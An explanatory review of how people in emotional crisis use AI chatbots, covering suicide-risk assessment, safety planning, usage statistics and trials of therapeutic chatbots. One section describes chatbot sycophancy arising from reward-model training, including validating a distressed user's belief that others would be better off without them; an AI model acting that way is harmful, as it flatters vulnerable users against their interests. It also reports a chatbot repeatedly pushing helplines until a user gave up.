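# AI chatbots and people in emotional crisis: use, harms, benefits and safe responses

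## What is an emotional crisis, and what is known to help?

A mental health crisis is a state in which distress overwhelms a person's usual ability to cope, with or without thoughts of suicide. People in crisis have long turned to relatives, doctors, clergy and telephone helplines. In the 2020s many also began to confide in AI chatbots, though few chatbot companies designed their products for this. A good reply depends on what the person is suffering from, how close they are to danger and what would help them, and clinicians can only partly answer those questions.

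### Depression, anxiety, grief and crisis

Clinicians diagnose depression when low mood, or a loss of interest in nearly everything, lasts at least two weeks alongside other symptoms such as broken sleep, exhaustion, guilt, poor concentration or thoughts of death. Many depressed people ruminate, going over their distress and its causes repeatedly without moving towards a solution. Anxiety disorders involve fear or worry that is out of proportion to any real danger, usually lasts for months, and restricts people's lives as they avoid whatever triggers it. They include panic disorder, social anxiety disorder and generalised anxiety disorder (worry that moves from one subject to the next). Anxious people often ask repeatedly for reassurance about what they fear, which brings brief relief but keeps the anxiety going. Depression and anxiety frequently occur together.

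Most bereaved people feel yearning, disbelief and waves of pain that ease over months, though they may never quite stop. This is not an illness, but intense, disabling grief that lasts well beyond the expected period can be diagnosed as prolonged grief disorder. For bereaved adults, the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires at least twelve months since the death, while the World Health Organization's classification requires only six, so the boundary is partly a convention.

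A crisis can occur with or without any of these conditions. Someone with no diagnosis may be in crisis after losing a job, while someone with severe, long-standing depression may be coping. A crisis may also pass within a day, whereas diagnoses describe a person's condition over weeks or months.

### From self-injury to attempt

Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describe suicidal risk as a continuum. At one end is non-suicidal self-injury, in which a person hurts themselves to relieve emotional pain and does not intend to die. Suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, begins with the passive wish to be dead and becomes active when the person thinks of killing themselves. Planning, intent, preparation and an attempt are further along. Although self-injury is defined by the absence of suicidal intent, it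 is relevant to suicidal risk because the same people often experience both self-injury and suicidal thoughts or behavior, and because past self-injury, like a past attempt, is among the most reliable indicators of later risk.

People move along this range quickly and in both directions. In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous week. For 42 days, participants used a phone app to rate from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to kill themselves at that moment and how much they intended to. The app prompted them five times a day and, on some days, added a burst of prompts every ten minutes for an hour. Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average. The widely spaced prompts alone gave an average of 9.5 hours for a spell of severe suicidal desire, compared with 1.4 hours when the researchers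 used the bursts. Two ratings made less than 45 minutes apart differed about a third of the time. Desire tended to rise before intent, and intent subsided sooner.

Participants varied widely around these averages. More than half most often rated their desire at zero, and some barely varied. But 31 people gave at least one rating of intent high enough to count as high-risk, and six of them did so only during the bursts, so a researcher checking every few hours would have missed them. Adolescents seem to fluctuate too. *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* reports substantial changes between ratings among 51 young inpatients in Germany who answered seven times a day for a week. A low rating is therefore weak evidence of how someone will feel an hour later. These fluctuations also give some hope, since a person who gets safely through the next hour or two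 may well feel less intent by then.

### How clinicians assess risk, and why they predict it badly

A clinician weighs what a person says outright, what they imply (that they are a burden, or belong nowhere), recent losses, isolation and, above all, what they have done before. The best-known structured tool is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or Columbia scale. Its questions about suicidal thoughts cover five levels of increasing severity: a wish to be dead; general thoughts of killing oneself; thoughts that include a possible method; some intention of acting; and a specific plan together with intent. Further questions cover how frequent and controllable the thoughts are, and whether the person has made preparations or an attempt, including one that they abandoned or that someone interrupted. Nurses, helpline workers and psychiatrists can use the scale to describe severity in the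 same terms.

Describing someone's present state is easier than predicting what they will do. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies, covering 35 million records, of algorithms trained to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Across the pooled groups of studies, the algorithms flagged between 45% and 82% of the people who later died by suicide or were treated in hospital for self-harm, and correctly left 91% to 95% of the others unflagged. Because these outcomes are rare, most of the people flagged are still false alarms.

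By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged person will have the outcome equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the rate at which the algorithm flags people who will have the outcome, divided by the rate at which it flags people who will not. Suppose an algorithm flags half of those who will die by suicide within a year and one in twenty of everyone else, which gives a ratio of ten. At the rate Spittal and colleagues use, about ten people in a general population of 100,000 will die by suicide within the year. The algorithm flags five of them and roughly 5,000 other people, so about one flag in a thousand is correct. Among patients leaving hospital after self-harm, about 2% die by suicide within the year, and 17% of the same algorithm's flags would be correct.

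Spittal and colleagues conclude that such algorithms do no better than the older questionnaires and are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. For people treated in hospital for self-harm, the researchers recommend that every patient receive an assessment of needs, treatment for risk factors that can be changed, and proven aftercare. Someone wrongly rated low-risk may soon act on thoughts they kept to themselves, and someone wrongly rated high-risk may be harmed by an unnecessary detention after their distress has passed. Assessment is still useful, because a clinician who learns that someone has a plan for tonight can act on it immediately, whatever that person's risk over the coming year.

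### What helps

The simplest step is to ask the person about suicide. Many people hold back for fear that the question will plant the idea, but researchers have repeatedly looked for this effect and not found it. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017), a meta-analysis of thirteen studies, found no significant harm from asking. *What's the harm in asking* pooled eight studies comparing people who were asked about suicide or self-injury with people who were not, and found no significant difference in suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* summarises work by Hennefield and colleagues (2026), who questioned 192 children, aged ten on average, every week or every month for a year. Repeated asking did not significantly raise the chance of a child answering yes. Among children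 with no history of suicidal thoughts, the estimate showed a slight increase that fell just short of statistical significance, and Hennefield and colleagues did not claim that asking carries no risk.

People without clinical training can ask someone about suicide. Gatekeeper training prepares teachers, relatives, colleagues and other laypeople to notice someone in danger and act. Its best-known form, QPR, teaches trainees to question the person directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help, and refer them to it. According to NREPP's *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, an entry in an American register of prevention programmes, the course takes one to two hours and includes role-play. It reliably changes how trainees feel about stepping in. *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training*, a Dutch study of about 9,000 people taking a similar online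 course, found that self-reported knowledge and confidence rose markedly. There is much less evidence that such training changes outcomes for people at risk. WSIPP, Washington State's public policy research institute, bases its estimate for QPR in schools on a single randomised study.

After someone discloses suicidal thoughts, the usual next step is a safety plan, a short document that the person and a helper write together. It lists, in the person's own words, the warning signs that a crisis is building, ways to cope alone, people and places that offer distraction or support, professionals to contact, and steps to make the surroundings safer, so a helpline number alone is not a safety plan.

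The evidence for safety planning in adults is good. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* describes a non-randomised study by Stanley and colleagues of 1,640 patients in the emergency departments of five American veterans' hospitals. Patients who made a safety plan and then received follow-up calls were about 45% less likely to show suicidal behaviour over six months than those who received usual care, and about twice as likely to attend an outpatient appointment. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that recruited 800 people at risk of suicide in two American jails and followed the 655 who returned to the community. Everyone received monitoring and emergency referral, and half were also assigned a planning session in jail followed by four to eight phone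 calls with the same clinician. Over a year, the planning group had 42% fewer suicide events (attempts, preparations, related hospital stays and deaths) and 55% fewer attempts.

In that trial, almost the same share of each group, a little under half, had no suicide event. The overall difference came largely from people with repeated crises. In the comparison group, 27 people had ten or more events, compared with 12 in the planning group. The number of weeks people spent with suicidal thoughts did not differ significantly between the groups. The plan and the calls seem to have done more to reduce how often people acted on suicidal thoughts than to prevent the thoughts.

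Neither study can separate the effect of the written safety plan from the effect of the follow-up calls. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies of safety planning as a standalone treatment for young people and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or returns to hospital, though the studies were small and open to bias. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a review of care outside hospitals, found that safety plans appear to work better with follow-up calls and coordinated referral than alone.

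Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) requires far more from everyone involved. The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed it for chronically suicidal people. The "dialectic" is between acceptance and change. The therapist takes the person's suffering seriously while insisting on new ways of dealing with it. Patients learn mindfulness, how to bear distress without making it worse, how to regulate emotion, and how to ask for what they need from others. The standard programme combines individual therapy, a skills group and telephone coaching during crises, with a consultation team to support the therapists. *The Effectiveness of Dialectical Behavior Therapy in Reducing Self‐Directed Violence and Suicidality* (Maxwell, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 83 studies. In those with a comparison group, DBT reduced self-harm of all kinds but had no significant effect on suicidal ideation or the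 use of crisis services. Studies without a comparison group showed larger improvements on all these outcomes, as expected when people enter treatment at their worst. For adolescents, *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents* rates the evidence that DBT reduces self-harm and suicidal ideation as moderate certainty, and the evidence on suicide attempts as very low certainty.

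Phone calls, coaching and therapy all involve another person who stays in contact. Stable relationships and a sense of belonging protect even people with serious risk factors, and clinicians regard a trusting relationship as the foundation of their work. That trust includes disagreement, so a skilled therapist who hears "I am a burden" acknowledges how painful that feels and then asks the patient to examine whether it is true. Connection also matters when one helper hands over to another. In a warm handoff, the first helper personally connects someone to the next source of help instead of giving them a number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. That is a narrower group than people in acute danger, for whom the case for warm handoffs rests more on the follow-up trials and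 clinical judgement.

### Why many people never reach care

By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Saltz and Leibowicz explain this with a model by the psychiatric researchers David Goldberg and Peter Huxley, in which a person gets care only if someone recognises the problem, the person discloses it, a professional refers them, and a service has room. Stigma stops people from disclosing, and cost, waiting lists and distance stop them at the last step. Effective treatments such as DBT can also remain scarce. Full DBT training takes ten days of teaching with six months of self-study in between, and Maxwell and colleagues describe an evaluation in community clinics in which only 55% of therapists finished, because of high staff turnover.

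Others stay silent because they fear the response. If a helpline judges the danger imminent, it may send the police or an ambulance without the caller's agreement, which is known as active rescue. The caller may then be hospitalised involuntarily. Some people who have been through this avoid helplines as a result, and members of minorities at greater risk of police violence have a further reason to avoid them. Such people may still very much want to talk, sometimes in the middle of the night, to someone who cannot have them detained.

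### Chatbots, and why they tend to agree

A chatbot answers at that hour, is often free and does not appear to judge. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on vast quantities of text to produce plausible continuations. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini help with any task. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI act as a friend, partner or fictional character. Purpose-built chatbots such as Wysa are designed and tested to provide mental health support. These labels describe what the makers intended, and users largely ignore them. General-purpose chatbots have by far the most users, so they have also become the default for people in crisis.

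Training can make chatbots sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. After a model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. The score reflects what raters liked, which overlaps with what is true or good for the user but is not the same thing. People tend to like agreement, so reward models learn to score agreeable answers higher. Sycophancy does little harm when someone is planning a holiday, but when someone writes that their family would be better off without them, a sycophantic reply may validate that belief as well as their pain.

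## How many people in distress use chatbots, and how?

OpenAI estimates that about one ChatGPT user in 700 showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a single week. In a survey of adults who use AI, nearly half of those in severe distress said they had ever turned to it for emotional support. These estimates can both be right because they measure different things in different groups, and neither gives the total number of people in distress who confide in chatbots.

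### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 statement, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, for example at the expense of their relationships or obligations, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

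ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives weekly figures of 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15% of 800 million) and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%). The attachment estimate is also 1.2 million. Adding the three figures would overstate the total because some people show more than one kind of sign.

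In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If the earlier shares still applied, 1.8 million users a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. The shares may have changed, though, because newer users may differ from earlier ones in age, country or reasons for using ChatGPT, and changes in how it replies may affect what people tell it.

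Estimating a yearly total from OpenAI's weekly figure of 1.2 million requires knowing how many people are counted in more than one week. The total could range from 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, to about 62 million, if the group was entirely new each week. Suicidal intent rises and falls within hours, so the total is probably well above the minimum, but OpenAI's figures do not narrow the range further.

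OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. Its detection system can't catch a useful share of real cases without some false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who had no suicidal plans, those errors would make up about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. The system will also miss some real cases, and the estimate leaves out people who only hint at their intentions. OpenAI did not publish the rate of false alarms or of missed cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

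OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. This share is smaller than the share of users, despite the broader criterion, because one conversation is enough to count a person for the week, and the same person may send dozens of unrelated messages. OpenAI gave no estimate for users with depression, anxiety or grief but no suicidal signs, who are probably far more numerous.

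### What people report in surveys

Surveys pick up much milder distress. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of these, 19.2%, equivalent to about 8.2 million young people, had used a chatbot for mental health advice. The odds were more than three times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14, and about twice as high for girls and young women as for boys and young men. Nine in ten of those who had sought advice called it somewhat or very helpful, though this measures satisfaction rather than improvement in symptoms.

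An earlier survey of the same age group, from February and March 2025, allows a rough comparison. Of its 1,058 respondents, 13.1% had sought mental health advice from generative AI, and the share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21 (HealthDay, *13 percent of US teens, young adults use generative AI*, 2025). *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (McBain, 2025) defined such advice as help "when feeling sad, angry, or nervous", a broad definition that includes many ordinary adolescent feelings.

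The share of young people who sought advice from chatbots rose from 13.1% in early 2025 to 19.2% in November, but the share of those users who did so at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. Regular users therefore made up about 8.6% of all young people in early 2025 and about 8.2% in November. The growth seems to have come mostly from people who had tried a chatbot or used one occasionally. Each survey included only one or two hundred users, so a modest change in regular use could easily have gone undetected.

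These surveys covered young people whether or not they were in distress. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, Dorit Hadar Shoval examined how use varies with distress among 584 adults in Israel who already used generative AI. Overall, 29.3% had used it for emotional support or advice on coping, compared with 47.0% of those in severe distress.

Participants also completed a questionnaire about how they relate to people close to them. Those who worried about being abandoned were more likely to seek support from AI, largely because they were more distressed. Participants who were uncomfortable depending on others were less likely to seek it than equally distressed participants who were comfortable doing so. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots mainly attract people who avoid closeness.

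The 47% figure covers only severely distressed people who use AI, so the share of all severely distressed adults must be lower. If half of those adults used AI, for example, the share would be 23.5%.

Larger studies also link distress with AI use. University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes research on nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI questions about health had 52% higher odds of showing signs of anxiety on screening questionnaires than those who didn't, and 46% higher odds for depression. Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* reports on a study of Ontario pupils from grade 4 (about age nine) upwards. It found that seeking emotional support from AI was linked to distress independently of loneliness. Neither study establishes whether the distress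 or the AI use came first, but a doctor or parent who learns that a young person confides in a chatbot still has a good reason to ask how they are.

### What people in crisis describe

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of what people do with a chatbot during a crisis. The researchers, from American universities, Microsoft and the charity Mental Health America, gathered written testimony from 53 adults in the United States and interviewed 16 experts. Six of the experts were clinicians, and the rest were advocates for groups such as students, rural communities and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

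The charity published the invitation on its website and in its newsletter in May and June 2025. Respondents had to have used AI during a mental health crisis. Each described the occasion they remembered best: what triggered it, why they chose AI, what they asked for and what they did afterwards. The researchers did not ask for transcripts, to protect respondents' privacy. About two-thirds of respondents had used ChatGPT.

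For 40% of respondents, the trigger was something painful in a relationship, such as a father's death, a partner's infidelity or a fight with family. Another 28% described the worsening of an existing condition, and 25% felt overwhelmed by life in general. Four people (8%) were having active thoughts of suicide. Trouble in a relationship often meant that respondents couldn't talk to the person they would normally have turned to. For example, one respondent was having problems with a boyfriend who was also their only support.

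About a third (32%) said they had no professional or friend available at that moment. Some of them had a regular therapist, but one clinician pointed out that crises also happen outside office hours. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3am. A similar share (33%) feared being judged. One respondent was distressed about being LGBTQ+ in a family and neighbourhood where coming out did not feel safe. About a quarter (26%) did not want to burden anyone. People in crisis often feel like a burden, so those who most need company may be especially inclined to choose a chatbot because they cannot tire it out.

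Many respondents rated family and friends as available to them but still chose the chatbot, at least on the night they described. Lack of access therefore does not fully explain their choice.

The largest group, 44%, used the chatbot to vent or as a journal. Another 19% wanted advice, including one person who discussed with ChatGPT whether to end a friendship and then had it help write the message. A further 11% wanted information about symptoms. One of them, who had health anxiety and whose heart rate had reached 200, asked when to go to hospital. Asking this once is sensible, but the expert who runs a support group for obsessive-compulsive disorder worried about people who keep asking, because each reassuring answer can contribute to the next round of anxiety.

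Of the 53 respondents, 42 were somewhat or extremely satisfied with the conversation, and the average rating was 4.11 out of 5. Afterwards, 60% took a step that Ajmani and colleagues classed as positive: 22% tried a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers count as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. One person, who called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge", became calm enough during the night to phone their therapist in the morning.

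None of these respondents reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. More than half had never tried a helpline in any crisis, and only three said they would often or always turn to one. One respondent grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to bed. Helplines help many of those who call, but a phone number alone did not get these respondents to call, although they were willing to accept help.

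The experts agreed that people who confide in a chatbot are already seeking help. They also thought that lasting recovery needs other people. Ajmani and colleagues therefore want chatbots to prepare users for human contact, for example by helping them work out whom to approach and what to say.

The way the researchers recruited respondents limits what the percentages can show. The study included only people who had used AI in a crisis and excluded anyone who had called a helpline but never used a chatbot, so it was unlikely to find that people prefer helplines. Followers of a mental health charity are probably more willing than most people to seek care and write about it. People who died after talking to a chatbot could not take part, and those who had been badly hurt may not have wanted to. Five of the ten authors worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot.

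There was no comparison group either. Severe suicidal states often pass within hours, so some of the 60% would have calmed down or called a friend without a chatbot. The testimony is much better evidence of why people turn to chatbots than of how chatbots affect them.

### What heavier use looks like

Most people who seek support from a chatbot do so occasionally. In McBain's early 2025 survey, 10 of the 112 young people who had sought advice did so daily or almost daily, and 30 hardly ever did. A few people use a chatbot to help them get through the day. One respondent to Ajmani and colleagues regularly asked a Character.AI chatbot for help with getting out of bed, brushing their teeth and going to sleep early, and was too embarrassed to tell other people.

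McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of young people who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it. They may still have told someone about their distress, since young people who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months had almost twice the odds of using a chatbot. Many doctors must therefore be treating young people without knowing that these patients are also getting advice from a chatbot.

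Emotional use is also concentrated in a small group. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, analysed more than three million conversations without anyone reading them. It used 25 automated classifiers, each of which prompted a language model to look for one cue, such as loneliness, a request for support or the chatbot's use of a pet name. It focused on ChatGPT's voice mode, in which people talk aloud, and identified heavy users as those who, on at least one day, were among the thousand people sending the most voice messages.

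Among about 6,000 of these heavy users, a typical classifier detected emotional cues in fewer than 1% of most people's conversations, or in none. In the top tenth of users, the classifiers detected such cues regularly, and for a few people in more than half of all conversations. Heavy use therefore does not necessarily mean frequent confiding.

These proportions may not apply to typed conversations. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. The classifiers also covered only English.

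Phang and colleagues followed the heavy users for up to three months. Emotional cues became less frequent or stayed about the same for most of them, but increased for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the increase was caused by the chatbot's behaviour or by events in people's lives, such as a bereavement or a separation.

The same team ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Most stayed close to the required total of 140 minutes, and a few went far beyond it. The 10% who spent the most time ended the month socialising less with other people and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Participants who were lonelier at the start tended to show more emotional cues in their conversations. Participants chose how much extra time to spend, so the trial does not establish that long use caused the changes.

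The evidence about night-time use is weaker because it comes from testimony and from what clinicians know about when crises happen. None of these studies counted emotional conversations after midnight, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people confide in a chatbot at length, in secret and in the middle of the night.

### Why surveys and classifiers give different figures

Much of the gap between 19.2% and 0.15% comes from different definitions. A survey can count a teenager who once asked a chatbot how to calm down before an exam, no matter how long ago, while OpenAI's estimate covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

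A rough calculation shows that a survey figure more than a hundred times larger than OpenAI's need not contradict it. In early 2025, about a third of the young people who sought advice from AI did so at least weekly, which is a little over 4% of all young people. In the testimony that Ajmani and colleagues collected, 8% of people were actively suicidal at the time. Applying that 8% to the 4% gives about 0.3%, which is within a factor of about two of OpenAI's figure. The calculation mixes teenagers with adults and sadness with crisis, so the result is not a reliable estimate.

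Each method also has its own sources of error. People answering a survey may forget a conversation, feel ashamed of it or disagree about what counts as advice, and those willing to answer may differ from those who are not. Phang and colleagues invited ChatGPT users to complete a questionnaire through a pop-up on the website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so many of the voice users they most wanted to hear from may never have seen the invitation. However, surveys can include users of any company's chatbot, and researchers can ask about feelings that users never typed into a chat.

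A classifier works from what people wrote, so its results do not depend on their memory or candour afterwards. But it can misclassify a song lyric, a novelist's research or worry about a friend as a personal disclosure. Such errors are more likely in long conversations if one flagged message marks the whole conversation.

Surveys and classifiers agree to some extent about who the emotional users are. Phang and colleagues had both survey answers and classifier results for about 400 people, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend also showed more emotional cues in their conversations. The methods are more likely to disagree about people who disguise what they are asking. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents, whose depression had worsened despite medication, asked the chatbot how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. She could report in a survey that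 she had sought help in a crisis, but a classifier would have only a general medical question to analyze.

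## Can a chatbot relieve depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts?

People with depressive symptoms who use a chatbot improve slightly more over a few weeks, on average, than those who get no extra help. The evidence on anxiety is less consistent. None of the trials described here had suicidal thoughts as its main outcome, and some researchers excluded the people most likely to have them.

### The Therabot trial

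Therabot is a mental health chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire began developing in 2019. It is generative, meaning a language model composes each reply, whereas older rule-based chatbots follow a script. The team trained the model on dialogues curated by experts and based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to test unhelpful thoughts and change their behaviour. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Therabot was the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial.

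Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports on 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They qualified by questionnaire scores, although Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls them "diagnosed". The trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Someone with suicidal thoughts who was not in treatment for them could still take part.

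The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could still use it without prompts for another four. Everyone completed questionnaires at the start, after four weeks and after eight.

The PHQ-9 measures depression with nine questions about the past two weeks and gives a score from 0 to 27. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that Therabot users' PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 6.13 points after four weeks and 7.93 after eight. The scores of people on the waiting list fell by 2.63 and 4.22. Clinicians generally regard a drop of five points as meaningful for a patient.

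The results for anxiety and weight concerns are easier to read as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores. A *d* of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On the anxiety questionnaire, the GAD-Q-IV, *d* was 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. On the Weight Concerns Scale, it was 0.82 after four weeks and 0.63 after eight. These estimates are imprecise because each group had so few people. The 95% confidence interval for anxiety at four weeks ran from 0.38 to 1.30, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

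Dartmouth publicised a 51% average reduction in depressive symptoms among Therabot users. That figure is their change since the start of the trial, and people on the waiting list improved by just over half as much without the app. The effect attributable to Therabot is the difference between the groups, about 3.7 points at eight weeks.

Trained staff read every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted the participant if something was wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it gave medical advice. When the software detected suicidal content, it displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

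Heinz and colleagues report that 95% of the group used the app, sending an average of 260 messages each. That makes about 26,000 messages, so if Therabot replied once to each, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. The rate per participant was much higher, with one correction for every eight participants and one safety intervention for every seven.

### What a waiting list cannot show

Low mood often lifts by itself, and people tend to join trials when they feel worst. Comparing chatbot users with people on a waiting list accounts for both, because the two groups recover naturally at the same rate, but it doesn't account for the effects of hope, attention or working on a problem every day. People on a waiting list also know that they are getting nothing yet, which may discourage them or lead them to put off other steps to get better. Everyone in the Therabot trial knew which group they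 were in, and they rated their own symptoms.

In a letter published by MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network made much the same complaint and added that Therabot's developers had tested their own product. Heinz and colleagues also want future trials to have active comparisons, including one with in-person therapy. Without such a trial, we can't rule out that a daily diary or a scripted app would have done as well.

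Nicholas Jacobson, senior author of the Therabot trial, said the results were comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". Users spent about six hours with the app, which Dartmouth equates to eight therapy sessions, and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. But the trial assigned nobody to a therapist, so the comparisons of results and bond both rely on studies of other patients. The volunteers were also an unusual group, since about 60% had a degree and all had answered an advertisement for an AI app.

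### Trials with tougher comparisons

*Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026) is the largest trial to compare a purpose-built chatbot with human treatment. It tested Kai, a chatbot with a human support team on call day and night. The participants were Israeli students with mild to moderate distress, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. The researchers assigned 336 of them to Kai for twelve weeks, 331 to face-to-face group therapy and 328 to a waiting list.

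ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that Kai users finished 2.17 points below the group therapy students and 2.15 points below the waiting list on a 21-point anxiety scale. Their depression scores were 1.99 points below the waiting list's. Most of this advantage remained three months after treatment ended. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

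Kai beat group therapy and no treatment by the same margin, so the students in group therapy must have ended the twelve weeks about as anxious as those who had no treatment. Because group therapy did not work for anxiety in this trial, Kai's lead over it doesn't show how Kai would compare with a therapy that did.

General-purpose chatbots have far more users in distress than therapeutic ones, but much less trial evidence. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. For three weeks, 44 people used ChatMind, an app that leads users towards small, practical steps, and 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes. Another 43 only filled in questionnaires.

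Compared with the questionnaire group, PHQ-9 depression scores fell with both ChatMind (*d* = 0.47) and ChatGPT (*d* = 0.44). Neither chatbot had a statistically significant effect on a second depression scale, anxiety or well-being. ChatMind did not do significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure, but the researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect only very large differences, so this does not show that the two are equivalent. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, against 62% of the ChatGPT group.

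Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress, and did not require participants to have any symptoms. They recruited partly through a well-being app from ChatMind's parent company. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The trial is therefore weak evidence that ordinary conversation with ChatGPT can lift mood a little in people who are mostly coping, and it doesn't show what happens when someone with severe depression talks to it all night.

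Two longer trials had conflicting results. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial that offered an app to some of 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, with no evidence of harm. The trial's size and length make this among the best evidence available, but it can't show how much the chatbot contributed. The app also had an emotional diary and structured courses, according to Tundra Space, which reproduces the registry entry. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a year's access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers.

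The largest improvements tend to come from studies without a comparison group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults using a chatbot from Slingshot AI, which was also involved in the research. After ten weeks, both depression (*d* = 0.93) and anxiety (*d* = 0.79) had fallen. These figures measure change since the start of the study, so they are not comparable with the effects in randomised trials. The averages also include the 57.2% of participants who did not respond at all.

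### What the pooled trials show

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. The chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by 0.21 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.41. That would be a little over one point on the PHQ-9 if scores varied as much as they did in the Therabot trial. The interval included zero when the researchers used a more cautious method suited to small sets of trials whose results differ. The reduction in anxiety, 0.14 standard deviations, was not statistically significant.

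The quality of the trials is a bigger worry than the size of the effect. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Few followed people beyond three months, and most included little information about safety.

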